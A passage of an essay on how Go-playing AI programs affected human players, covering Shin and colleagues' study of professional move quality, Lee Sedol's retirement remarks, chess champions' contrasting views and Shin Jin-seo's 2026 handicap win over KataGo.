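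Leela Zero was free, and anyone could use it to analyze any position. The commentators who analyzed AlphaGo's games for the American Go Association used it to check their judgments. Online servers began to offer an AI review after each game, and tournaments began restricting AI assistance. Players came to see such programs as a study aid and, in competition, as a way to cheat. Amateurs still ask stronger players why a move works, because the programs don't explain it in words.

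A 2021 study by Shin and colleagues, which Minocher summarizes, measured what this access did for professionals. It covered 1.3 million moves and used a neat comparison group, South Korean players doing military service, who couldn't use Go programs. Roughly, the effect of access is

$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with access}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{without access}}$$

where "before" and "after" stand for the quality of the players' moves before and after the programs became available. The players with access improved and the soldiers didn't. The improvement came after the open-source programs, which let players see how a program evaluated its options, and not after AlphaGo, which had shown only its moves. Soldiers presumably had less time to practice as well, but that wouldn't explain why the others improved when they did. This is firmer evidence than any of the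 opinion surveys, since it records what people did and has a group to compare them with.

### "A game with a predetermined answer"

Lee Sedol retired in 2019. In an interview quoted in *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns* (2024), he said, "I could no longer enjoy the game". In *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he told The Blue Roof that Go had become "a game with a predetermined answer", and that playing it was now mostly about how closely one studied AI. He still credited AlphaGo with moves that convention would have kept human players from considering.

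Lee knows what AlphaGo did to his own career, but other champions reacted differently to a similar defeat. According to The Decoder, the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen think chess programs are instructive and haven't harmed the game. A player on Minocher's forum told someone who had lost interest in Go that the two best chess programs of the time, Stockfish and Komodo, had grown much stronger but still played in very different styles, so stronger programs had not revealed a single best way to play.

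Lee's complaint is about what remains for a professional to do. Shin Jin-seo's handicap win over KataGo in 2026 gives some support to both sides, because Shin prepared by studying KataGo, much as Lee described, and used what he learned to beat it.

정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, took the win as proof that human creativity and research still have value. The article, published the day after Shin's first win, reads in places like an advertisement for the match's sponsor, a publisher of mathematics workbooks. 정's observation that the best players now train with AI instead of relying only on experience and intuition is sounder, and it agrees with Shin and colleagues' data.

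Teachers and casual players have left much less evidence than professionals. *Chimin Oh*, a University of Oxford profile of a doctoral student, describes ongoing research on how Go programs have affected each of these groups.
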